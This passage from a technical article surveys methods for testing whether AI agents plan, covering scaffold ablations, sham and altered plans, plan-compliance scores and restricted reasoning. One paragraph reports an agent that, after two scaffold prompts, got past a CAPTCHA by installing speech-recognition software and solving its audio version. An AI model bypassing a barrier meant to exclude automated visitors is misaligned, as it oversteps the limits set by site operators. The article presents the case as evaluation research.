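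The logs show that some runs failed for mundane reasons. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished. In one matched pair, the model Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two scaffolds when it started an image editor without telling it to quit. PI waited until the whole task timed out. The other scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model then worked out what was wrong and finished the task. PI never gave the model an error to respond to, so the failed run doesn't show that the model was unable to recover, even though it looks that way.

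Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't isolate the effect of any component. They also counted only one run per task, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

### Removing a planning tool

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold whose parts they could remove separately. Its planning component consists of system prompt instructions for keeping a plan, a first-turn reminder to make one, a tool the model can use to update it, and a step that shows the model the current plan again on every turn. To remove planning, the researchers took out all four and kept the loop, the other tools and the handling of old context the same.

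They tested three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 model and one model from Mistral. On the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Model | Solved, with / without planning tool | Ended with no edit, with / without | Cost per task, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 13.6% | 27.8% / 68.6% | $0.09 / $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 46.6% | 24.4% / 15.6% | $0.34 / $0.25 |
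| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 67.8% | 2.4% / 1.4% | $2.33 / $3.31 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% / 69.0% | 1.2% / 2.0% | $3.14 / $4.65 |

Only the smallest model's success rate changed significantly, nearly doubling with the tool. The middle column suggests that the tool helped by keeping runs from ending early, which is a simpler explanation than better planning. Without the tool, more than two-thirds of the small model's runs ended before it had edited anything, and the median run lasted 5 turns. With the tool, the median was 40 turns.

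Fixing a bug requires an edit, so we can also calculate how often the small model succeeded once it had made one. With the tool, it made an edit in 72.2% of runs and solved 25.2% of all runs, so about 35% of the runs with an edit succeeded. Without the tool, it made an edit in 31.4% and solved 13.6%, or about 43% of the runs with an edit. The tool helped the model make an edit in many more runs, but the edits were no more likely to be right.

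The tool didn't necessarily make the edits worse, since the runs that reached an edit without it were probably on easier bugs. But persistence alone could explain the whole gain. To check, an evaluator could replace the planning component with an equally long and frequent reminder to keep going until the code has been edited and tested. If the success rate stays at 25%, the plan itself contributed nothing. A stricter control is a sham plan, which has the form of a plan without its useful content.

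For the two strongest models, the tool mostly saved money. Their costs fell by about 30% because they spent fewer turns checking fixes they had already made. This is evidence that the tool helped them stop at a better time, not that it helped them plan ahead.

Fan and colleagues say they measured the effect of a persistent planning scaffold, not of planning in general. A model without the tool can still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that strong models can do without planning, either. The team also ran each task only once per setting and removed the tool from only one configuration of the scaffold.

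### Components that depend on each other

A component's effect can depend on which other components are present. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on question-answering and maths tasks. The planning component was an instruction to break the task into subgoals. An 8-billion-parameter model was tested on questions that combine facts from several documents, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer. When the model had only tools, adding planning lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.222. When it also had instructions for structured reasoning and self-reflection, adding planning lowered its score from 0.220 to 0.170.

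These were tasks of at most four steps, mostly with small models, so we shouldn't conclude that planning instructions generally do harm. A formula that gave each component a fixed effect also predicted the scores better than one that allowed for interactions between pairs. But removing planning from a full scaffold can give a different estimate of its effect than adding it to a bare one, so an evaluator should test four configurations: a bare scaffold and a full one, each with and without the planning component.

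Components with the same name may also do different jobs. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) describes scaffolds built separately for three models. Removing the "controller" lowered Gemini's score by 13.4 points, Qwen's by 4.8 and GPT-OSS's by 1.0. However, depending on the scaffold, the controller might put experiments in order, track state or manage answer submission. Only the first resembles planning, so the evaluator has to check what the component does before attributing its effect to planning.

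### A planner with no language model

A scaffold can also do all the planning itself. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) takes a program that plays a version of Battleship and splits it into layers. The player has 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8×8 board and can ask up to 15 questions about where they are. Some of the information it receives is wrong.

The bottom layer is a greedy policy. It keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships, updates them after each shot, and always fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. The planning layer simulates one step ahead for each available shot or question and favours those that should narrow down the possible arrangements most. Neither layer calls a language model.

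| System | Games won, out of 54 | Questions per game | Turns that use a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy shooting | 27 (50.0%) | 0 | 0% |
| With planning | 40 (74.1%) | 11.9 | 0% |
| With reflection layer, switched off | 31 (57.4%) | 8.0 | 0% |
| With reflection layer, switched on | 30 (55.6%) | 8.0 | 0% |
| With occasional revision by a language model | 29 (53.7%) | 8.9 | 4.3% |

Adding the planning layer led to 13 more wins, and all the later versions did worse. Jung and Son describe the confidence intervals for the first two rows as non-overlapping, but the intervals they report, 37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%, overlap slightly. The improvement may still be real, since intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. An ordinary test of the two win rates gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. This is somewhat too low, because the test treats the 54 games as independent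 when they were played on 18 boards, three times each.

A bigger problem is that the planning layer also introduced questions. The greedy player asked none, so some or all of the gain could come from having more information. Jung and Son reply, correctly, that the planner chooses which questions to ask and when, but they didn't test a greedy player that asks the same number of questions on a fixed schedule. In the later rows, the reflection layer brought in a different policy for asking questions. The number of questions fell by a third, and the win rate dropped by 17 points even with reflection switched off. The drop therefore can't be due to reflection, and it is consistent with questions mattering a great deal.

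For an evaluator of language models, the most important comparison is with a model playing alone. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning and none of these layers, won 77.8% of its games, about the same share as the planning layer. Two models without reasoning won none. So a win rate of around 75% could come from a model reasoning on every turn or from a program that never calls a model.

### A minimal baseline and what to log

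A test of whether the model plans should therefore include a run in a minimal scaffold, meaning a single loop with a shell, a way to edit files and plain descriptions of the tools. This scaffold contains no suggested workflow, worked examples, planning tool, helper agents or automatic reminders to check the work. If the agent chooses correctly in this run, it didn't need the scaffold to plan for it.

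A minimal baseline should still include time limits on commands, readable error messages and enough room for the context, because these let the model see what happened without advising it what to do. PI had no time limit, so ordinary mistakes caused runs to fail. Its bare design still suited GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands. Astra got its best scores with PI on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used.

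The final score is not enough to interpret the comparison. The evaluator should also log:

- the exact text the model received on each turn, including any plan or reminder that the scaffold inserted;
- the versions of the model and scaffold, the token and time budgets, and the number of retries;
- whether each important step came from the model alone, from the model after a prompt by the scaffold, or from the scaffold itself;
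- rejected or malformed tool calls;
- why the run ended, such as a finished answer, a time limit, an API error or software that stops repetitive runs.

Knowing whether the model or the scaffold started a step can change how we interpret a run. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user for help. Two of them ended the run there. The third automatically sent two messages telling the model to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. According to the log, the scaffold prompted the model to continue past a barrier it arguably should have respected. Someone who saw only the outcome would probably conclude that the model was more resourceful in the third scaffold.

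Evaluators should also decide beforehand which error each component is supposed to prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) does this for a memory component, where the target error was repeating an observation at least three times when its result was already known. The agent made this error in 14 tasks with the memory and in 48 without it. For a planning component in the key task, the target error would be using the key on the near cupboard when the far one is correct. If removing the planner lowers the success rate but doesn't make this error more common, the planner was probably helping in some other way, such as keeping the agent working.

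### The risk of underestimating the model

The main objection to minimal scaffolds is that they may make a model look worse than it is, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Developers increasingly train models inside a particular scaffold, and a model that has learned to work with a to-do list and certain tools may do badly without them even if it can plan.

Studies of small and medium-sized models provide good evidence for this. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 13.5 points in the scaffold used for its training, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that models did worse in unfamiliar scaffolds than in the one used for training. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in several scaffolds. Training raised its score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 points in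 Qwen Code, the scaffold from Qwen's own developer. The gain in Qwen Code was probably small because the model already knew how to work in it. If so, its original score in Codex greatly understated its ability.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a sparse scaffold in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, then tested it with a scaffold that listed the currently possible actions. It scored 20.7 points lower than a model trained with the list throughout. Although this experiment added help instead of removing it, the result shows how closely a model can adapt to its training conditions.

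Even the names of the tools can matter, and when an agent fails because it calls a tool that doesn't exist, the failure isn't evidence about its planning. When Kim and colleagues renamed and regrouped the tools, one model trained in the sparse scaffold succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any of this training. Models trained this way kept calling nonexistent tools. Fan and colleagues saw something similar when they left their smallest model with only a shell. On Terminal-Bench, two-thirds of its runs ended after it called a nonexistent tool.

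The objection is weaker for the leading models, which seem to adapt better. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex, although OpenAI makes both. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but only by 3.5 and 1.1 points. On the third, however, it scored 49% in Claude Code and 30% in PI, so we can't assume that a strong model will do well in every scaffold.

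The best response is to test the agent in two scaffolds. One is the model's usual scaffold, with the same tools and tool names but without the planning component. The other is the minimal scaffold. If the agent makes the right first choice in the minimal scaffold, under-elicitation doesn't matter, because the model has shown that it can make that choice without help. If it fails there but succeeds in its usual scaffold without the planning component, the unfamiliar interface probably caused the failure. If it fails in both, the evaluator should check the log for malformed tool calls and early stops before attributing the failure to the agent's planning.

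If a model is open, an evaluator can also train it briefly in the new scaffold before testing it, but this may not be enough. Kim and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a fifth of the original training budget. Its success rate in their most informative scaffold rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below that of a model trained in that scaffold from the start.

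## Testing whether a written plan guides the agent

Even in a minimal scaffold, an agent may write a plan before it starts work. The plan may determine what the agent does next, or the agent might have done the same things without it. To find out, an evaluator can change the plan and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Five versions of the plan

A full test runs the agent on the same tasks in five conditions:

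- no plan;
- a sham plan, which has the length and format of a real plan but none of its useful content;
- the agent's own plan, written before it acts;
- an oracle plan, which the evaluator knows to be correct;
- an altered plan, which is a real plan with one important step changed.

Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sham plan and no plan | The effect of extra text that looks like a plan |
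| Oracle plan and sham plan | The effect of useful content |
| Own plan and sham plan | The effect of content the agent can produce itself, plus any benefit from the act of writing it |
| Own plan and oracle plan | What the agent loses because its plans are imperfect |
| Altered plan and original plan | Whether changing the content changes the actions |

In the key task, the oracle plan tells the agent to open the far cupboard, take the red stone to the mill and then the kiln, and use the white disc on the safe. An equally long sham plan might tell it to consider its options, work in order and check its progress. If the agent opens the far cupboard more often with the oracle plan than with the sham plan, the plan's content caused the difference. The agent must sometimes choose wrongly without a plan, or the oracle plan can't improve its choices.

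When the agent writes its own plan, the effect of the plan's content is harder to isolate, because writing the plan also gives the model extra computation. One solution is to show the agent a plan it wrote in an earlier run of the same task, so that it has the content without the extra computation.

In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), experimenters alter a model's intermediate text, either by correcting a wrong version or by changing it so that it implies a different answer. If the model relies on the text, its answer should change to match. The method uses tasks in which the intermediate text completely determines the answer, such as a marking scheme whose item scores add up to a grade. An agent, however, can have a good reason to depart from its plan. If it doesn't follow an altered plan, it may have ignored the plan or noticed the mistake.

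### Real plans and scrambled text

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) contains the most direct test so far of whether a plan's content matters. The test used the retail tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change orders. In one condition, the agent received a plan written by hand for that task. In the sham condition, it received shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and the same label marking them as a task plan.

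For example, when a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp, the real plan tells the agent to identify the customer, look up the order, find a larger bottle and a brighter lamp, get confirmation and make the exchange. Both plans are 95 words long, but the sham plan is gibberish about orders, payments and addresses.

The main analysis covers 265 pairs of runs from four models and 23 tasks, matched by model, task and repetition. Agents succeeded in 19 more runs with the real plans than with the sham plans, a difference of 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The sham plans did 1.89 points better than no plan, so confusion caused by gibberish probably doesn't explain the real plans' advantage. But the interval for that comparison runs from −3.45 to 7.09, so the gibberish could have done some harm.

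The results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Success with no plan | Real plan minus sham | Sham minus no plan | Own plan minus sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.3% | +13.4 | −4.5 | +3.0 |
| Doubao Pro | 52.2% | +4.3 | +7.2 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-32k | 11.6% | −1.4 | +7.2 | −7.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 10.2% | +13.3 | −3.4 | +16.9 |

Kimi's results show why a sham plan is worth including. Kimi did 5.8 points better with the real plan than with no plan, and 7.2 points better with gibberish. Both differences could easily be noise, but an evaluator without the sham condition would have seen a modest benefit from planning and had no reason to doubt that the plan's content had helped.

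The overall result depends heavily on DeepSeek and Qwen, and its interval includes zero if either is left out. No single model's result is significant after correction for the number of models tested. Qwen and Kimi had similar success rates without a plan, but a plan affected them very differently, so a model's weakness doesn't predict how much a plan will help it.

Plans helped more on complex tasks, with a gain of 13.0 points on tasks whose reference solutions had more actions and 2.1 points on the others. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it comes from a single split of 23 tasks. The split also sorts tasks by execution length rather than planning depth. Even when each step is obvious, a plan can serve as a checklist that keeps the agent from forgetting one.

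Only Qwen clearly benefited from writing its own plan. It did about as well with its own plans as with the handwritten ones, while the other three models did somewhat worse with their own. Qwen's gain may have come from the extra model call used to write the plan. Showing Qwen a plan from an earlier run would test this.

The sham plan matches the real plan in length and packaging but isn't readable, an important weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A better sham would be a coherent plan for retail tasks in general, without any details of the specific task. If agents did as well with that as with the real plan, they would have needed only a reminder of the usual procedure.

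The real plans may also have helped by giving the agent facts about the customer. The plan for the bottle and lamp mentions that the customer prefers a lamp with an AC adapter, which an agent would normally have to learn from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues have no full record of what whoever wrote the plans knew. The 7-point gain therefore shows that task-specific text helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of such facts.

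Anyone repeating this test should use more tasks. In a simulation of a smaller study with one model and 23 tasks, an effect of about 7 points was statistically significant only 14% of the time. Doubling the number of tasks raised this to just 18%.

### An earlier placebo test

Two years earlier, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati had tried a similar control on ReAct in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They changed the thoughts in the worked examples that the agent reads before a household task. The original thoughts contain guidance, such as a note that the agent has found a spray bottle and should now take it. The placebo replaced these thoughts with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."

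| Model | Success with original thoughts | With placebo thoughts | With subtasks in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Verma and colleagues concluded that the placebo worked about as well as real guidance. That conclusion is fair for the first three models but not for Claude Opus, the best of the four, whose success rate fell by nearly half with the placebo. But Opus's success rate also fell to 30% when the examples contained failed actions with correct explanations of why they failed, so its drop with the placebo may reflect sensitivity to any change in the examples rather than the loss of useful guidance.

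The published version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added newer models and an online-shopping simulation and reached the same conclusion. The placebo replaced guidance in examples of other tasks, not a plan for the current task, and the agent could still work out what to do from the actions in those examples. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test by replacing the plan for the task itself.

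### Measuring whether agents follow a plan

With coding agents, evaluators can also compare the plan with the steps the agent takes. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent by four models under eight plan settings. One setting kept the standard four-phase plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), and another deleted it from the prompt. The other six left out reproduction, left out validation, added regression tests, added a summary of the changes, moved patching before reproduction, or repeated the plan every five steps.

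They measured how closely each run followed its plan with a score from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of kinds of unplanned phase the agent adds.

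Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before it looks through the code, then patches the bug and validates the patch. Its coverage and fidelity are 1 and its order is 3/4, so it scores 0.91. An agent that looks through the code, patches the bug and stops has coverage and order of 1/2, and scores 0.63. A skipped phase counts twice because it lowers both coverage and order.

The score measures how much a run resembles the plan, not whether the plan caused the resemblance. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, followed the standard plan closely when given it, but most of its runs went through the same phases in the same order even without a plan. An evaluator should also score the runs without a plan against the standard plan, and count only the difference as an effect of the plan.

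Incomplete plans give better evidence that agents read their instructions. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan at all, evidently because they took the omission as guidance. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. This makes sense if an agent without a plan follows its own complete workflow, and an incomplete plan leads it to skip part of that workflow.

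The harm varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when the plan left out validation, a step it often skipped anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with incomplete plans, but mostly because it stopped formatting its tool calls correctly. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. Its failures therefore reflect its sensitivity to the prompt more than its need for a complete plan.

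Removing the whole plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The two DeepSeek models lost the most, even though they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small. So a plan may help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. It may simply keep the agent from stopping too early, as the plan-tracking tool seemed to do for a small Nemotron model. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but there was no sham reminder for comparison, so it's unclear whether the plan's content mattered.

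### Learned workflows and remembered fixes

Without a plan, each model had its own typical workflow. Devstral-small usually went through all four phases, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to patching. All of them used the same scaffold on the same bugs, so if they had been working out a procedure for each bug, we would expect the procedure to depend more on the bug and less on the model. The differences between models suggest that they learned these workflows in training, though GPT-5 mini is a partial exception because it reproduced hard bugs more often than easy ones.

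Devstral-small also kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when the plan gave the opposite order. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring an effective workflow to a poor instruction. Habit could explain it just as well, because the more effective order is also the familiar one. A better test would use bugs for which the familiar order is a bad idea, such as a bug that appears only on hardware the agent doesn't have. Trying to reproduce that bug first wastes the budget, so an agent that still tries is probably following a habit.

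Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model remembers the fix. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, and training data may include the fixes or successful attempts at the same tasks. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose results varied between repeated runs, each model still solved between 4 and 16 bugs without a plan that it had failed to solve with one. With the plan, the models had written faulty reproduction tests and repeatedly failed them, but without it they skipped the tests and wrote the correct patch. The models may have sensibly skipped an unnecessary step, but they may also have remembered the patch.

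To check for contamination, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, which is less likely to be in the training data. Compliance fell by 13% on average, but these bugs are also harder, so the drop may be due to difficulty rather than contamination. The sample was only 31 bugs, and at least one model had already solved each of them with the standard plan. Selecting bugs this way makes the standard plan look better than the alternatives. A better check would compare bugs reported after the models' training ended with older bugs of similar difficulty.

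### How long a plan affects the model's computation

A plan might guide the first few actions and then lose its influence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the model with a method they call replay pairing. They asked an agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld to write a plan before its second action, then let it continue. Next, they replayed the same run with the request and the plan removed but all the later thoughts, actions and observations unchanged. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, which are the activations at a particular layer, in the two versions:

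contrast = 1 − cos(*h* with plan, *h* without plan)

The contrast is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second for Llama-3.1-70B, across 80 tasks and 15 layers. It fell similarly in a smaller Llama model, from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta point out that the two histories differ in length, token positions and conversation structure, as well as in the plan's content. At the first action, only one history ends with a plan. One action later, both end with the same text, so we would expect the contrast to fall even if the plan still mattered. The fall therefore doesn't show that the model forgets its plan after one action. Later thoughts may also repeat parts of the plan, which puts its content back into the history that is supposed to lack it. Mehta and Datta suggest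 that future tests use filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases to isolate the effect of the plan's content.

The pattern didn't hold in Qwen3-32B with visible reasoning, where the contrast grew over the run, to about 0.13 at the latest actions measured. That experiment had only 15 tasks and longer runs, so it isn't a controlled comparison with Llama. Reasoning models are also harder to test because their reasoning often restates the plan. When the researchers removed the reasoning from only one history, the hidden states differed even before there was a plan, so an evaluator has to edit both histories in the same way.

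A separate experiment tested behaviour by removing parts of the agent's history. With its full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. The model succeeded in 22.0% when the software kept only the system prompt and the last four messages, and in 20.7% when it also kept the plan. So the plan couldn't replace the rest of the history. This doesn't show that the plan is useless, because an agent that has lost its observations may not know which steps it has completed. The experiment didn't include a condition that deleted the plan and kept everything else.

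### Declared plans and executed plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household tasks, two web benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified. Each model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan, and then ran in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

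Agents usually didn't preserve the plan. On the household tasks, SWE-bench and the web benchmark Mind2Web, they preserved it in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On the other web benchmark, WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. They preserved longer plans less often. On household tasks, agents preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

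Some of this decline is again due to longer plans having more steps that can fail. An agent that carries out each planned step 80% of the time will complete 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates were close to these. The other two models' rates fell faster than a constant per-step rate would explain, so they may have followed each step of long plans less faithfully, or the long plans may have come from harder tasks.

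Skipping a planned step isn't always a mistake. If an agent plans to search three cabinets and finds the object in the first, it has no reason to search the other two, but the check would still count the plan as broken. It is also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but agents clearly do often depart from their plans.

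Writing a plan also made little difference to success. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, agents with a plan did between 2.4 points worse and 4.4 points better than agents without one. How good a plan looked was a poor predictor of success. When a language model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18. This may partly be because most plans received high grades, but evaluators still shouldn't treat a sensible-looking plan as evidence that it helped.

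Oota and colleagues report much higher success when software enforces the plan. DeepSeek's success on household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, but the software achieved this by carrying out several candidate plans and choosing the best result. A fairer comparison is with software that makes the agent follow a single plan without revising it. Such software raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 56% and Gemma 4's from 15% to 52%, but barely changed Qwen3.6's (54% to 55%). Enforcement can clearly help some models, but any gain should be attributed to the whole system, including the software.

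### Following, ignoring and departing from a plan

An evaluator can make a small change to the key task to distinguish an agent that ignores a plan from one that checks it. Suppose there are two far cupboards, each with a red stone. In the original version, either cupboard leads to the 100 coins, and the plan names one of them at random. In the twin version, the kiln's recipes are swapped, so both red stones are worthless and the near cupboard is right, but the plan still names a far one.

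| Original version | Twin version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the far cupboard that the plan names | Opens the near cupboard | The plan guides the agent, and the agent checks it against the rules |
| Opens the far cupboard that the plan names | Opens the far cupboard that the plan names | The agent follows the plan without checking it |
| Opens a far cupboard, regardless of which one the plan names | Opens the near cupboard | The agent ignores the plan and works out the choice itself |
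| Opens a far cupboard, regardless of which one the plan names | Opens a far cupboard | The agent ignores both the plan and the change in the rules |

An agent that ignores the plan will still open the named cupboard about half the time, so the evaluator needs many runs with different pairs of cupboards.

Following a written plan shows that the text affects the agent's actions. If somebody else wrote the plan, this is evidence of reliable execution but not of planning. If the agent wrote it, the evaluator also needs to know whether the plan came from looking ahead. An agent that always writes "open the far cupboard" and then does so is following a plan that came from habit. The text is good evidence of planning only if changing the situation changes the plan the agent writes, and changing the plan then changes what the agent does.

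If an agent ignores its written plan, this shows only that the plan didn't determine its action. The agent may have followed a learned workflow, but it may also have planned in its later reasoning or in its activations. A low compliance score is therefore not evidence that an agent can't plan.

A useful departure from the plan can be the best evidence of the three, because the agent must notice that the plan would lead to a bad result. But the departure doesn't count if the better action is also the agent's habit, as it was when Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them. The agent must also follow the plan when it is right, since an agent that departs from every plan will sometimes be right by accident.

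## Varying the visible reasoning

An evaluator can test whether an agent plans in its activations or in the reasoning it writes just before acting by restricting or changing that reasoning and checking whether the agent's first choice changes. If an agent solves both twins of the key task when it can write out its reasoning, but does no better than guessing when it can't, it probably needs to write in order to plan.

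### What writing adds to the computation

The forward pass that produces each token runs through a fixed number of layers. Within a pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. In a standard model, a result in the top layer can't return to the bottom layer for further processing unless the model writes it as text, which becomes input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that any sufficiently long computation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one must therefore pass through the text.

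Writing lets the model store intermediate results and compute more steps in sequence. In the key task, a model that writes "the red stone becomes green powder" has recorded the mill's output, so later passes can start from green powder and look up what the kiln does to it. Each line needs only one lookup, so the model can trace a long chain if it makes no mistakes. Without writing, the model has to trace the whole chain from the stone to the safe within the layers of a single pass. A model might therefore plan through eight machines when it writes out the steps, but only three when it doesn't.

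### The conditions to run

The evaluator gives the agent the same tasks under seven conditions:

| Condition | What stays fixed | What the first choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | Everything | The agent's usual ability |
| No reasoning | The model, task and rules | What writing contributes in total, including extra computation |
| Length cap | The same, plus the habit of reasoning before answering | How much writing the choice needs |
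| Contentless filler | The number of tokens before the answer | Whether extra tokens help when they say nothing useful |
| Truncated reasoning | The agent's own text up to the cut | When the choice becomes settled |
| Edited reasoning | The length and almost all the wording | Whether the choice depends on the edited step |
| Reasoning passed to another model | The text | Whether the text is enough for a different reader to choose correctly |

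Capping an agent's reasoning tests something different from cutting it, because an agent that knows about a cap can write more tersely. To make a cut, the evaluator lets the agent reason without a limit, then removes the end of the reasoning and has the agent answer immediately. The best place to cut in the key task is just before the agent first mentions the kiln, since only the kiln's recipes differ between the twins. If the agent still gets both twins right, it didn't need to write out the kiln step.

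For the edited condition, the evaluator could change "green powder becomes a white disc" to "green powder becomes a black disc" in the reasoning and leave the rules unchanged. If the agent switches to the near cupboard, its choice depended on that line. If it doesn't switch, it may have ignored the line, or it may have checked the rules and found the error. A useful control is a second edit that rewords the line without changing its meaning, which should not affect the choice. Chen and colleagues also compared several edits in their study of four-in-a-row.

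When passing reasoning to another model, the evaluator should remove any sentence that names the chosen cupboard, so that the second model can't copy the answer. The second model should fail the task without help and should answer immediately. If it chooses correctly with reasoning from the same twin and wrongly with reasoning from the other twin, the text contains the information that decides the choice, but this doesn't prove that the first model used that information.

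Suppose an agent gets both twins right in 90% of eight-machine pairs with normal reasoning, 22% with no reasoning and 24% with filler. Guessing can get up to 25%, so there is no sign that the agent can look that far ahead without writing out its reasoning. If it also gets 85% of two-machine pairs right without reasoning, it evidently understands the task and can answer immediately.

Reasoning can also help an agent carry out a plan, as it did in the dictionary-sum task, where there was almost nothing to plan. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with an oracle plan in the prompt. If removing the reasoning lowers the completion rate just as much when the agent already has a correct plan, the reasoning was mostly helping with execution.

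### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

An agent that can't reason privately may instead reason in a message to the user, a code comment, a scratch file or a long search query, and then read that text on the next turn. It can also write a short program that searches through the options. The system as a whole then plans, but the model's forward passes don't do the search.

An agent with its reasoning switched off can still use past commands and their results as notes. It runs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a ten-token command takes ten passes, and each pass can read those notes. Over fifty actions, the agent can therefore work out more than it could in a single pass.

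For the first decision, before the agent has written any notes, the cleanest test is to have it answer with a single token, such as "near" or "far". For later decisions, the evaluator can remove comments and messages from the context and delete scratch files, but the commands and results will still carry some information. It also helps to check how many hidden reasoning tokens the developer's software reports, because a low reasoning setting may not switch reasoning off completely.

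### How far ahead models can look in one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how deeply models can plan without writing out their reasoning, using a task much like the twins. The model reads a list of the connections in a star graph, which has a central node and several branches of equal length. It is also given the name of the node at the end of one branch, and it must name the first node on that branch. All the branches look the same from the centre, so no local score helps. The model has to trace the connections, most likely backwards from the end.

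The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on its final answer. A tiny eight-layer transformer learned to solve graphs three steps deep. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven with its reasoning switched off. Models that learned to write out the backward search solved graphs twenty steps deep, the deepest the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

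These depths are generous, because a model passed a depth if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4 might therefore be only slightly better than chance at seven steps.

The limit also seems to come more from training than from the architecture. Language models trained on six-step graphs never beat guessing, but models trained on five-step graphs could solve some graphs eight steps deep. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of easy and hard graphs. Models can evidently run deeper searches than they can discover from feedback on the final answer alone. A model that fails without written reasoning may therefore never have learned the procedure, even if it has enough layers to run it.

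### Time horizons without reasoning

Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, asked more broadly how difficult a task models can complete with no chain of thought. They extended Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), which used easy maths problems. Their study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning before they answered.

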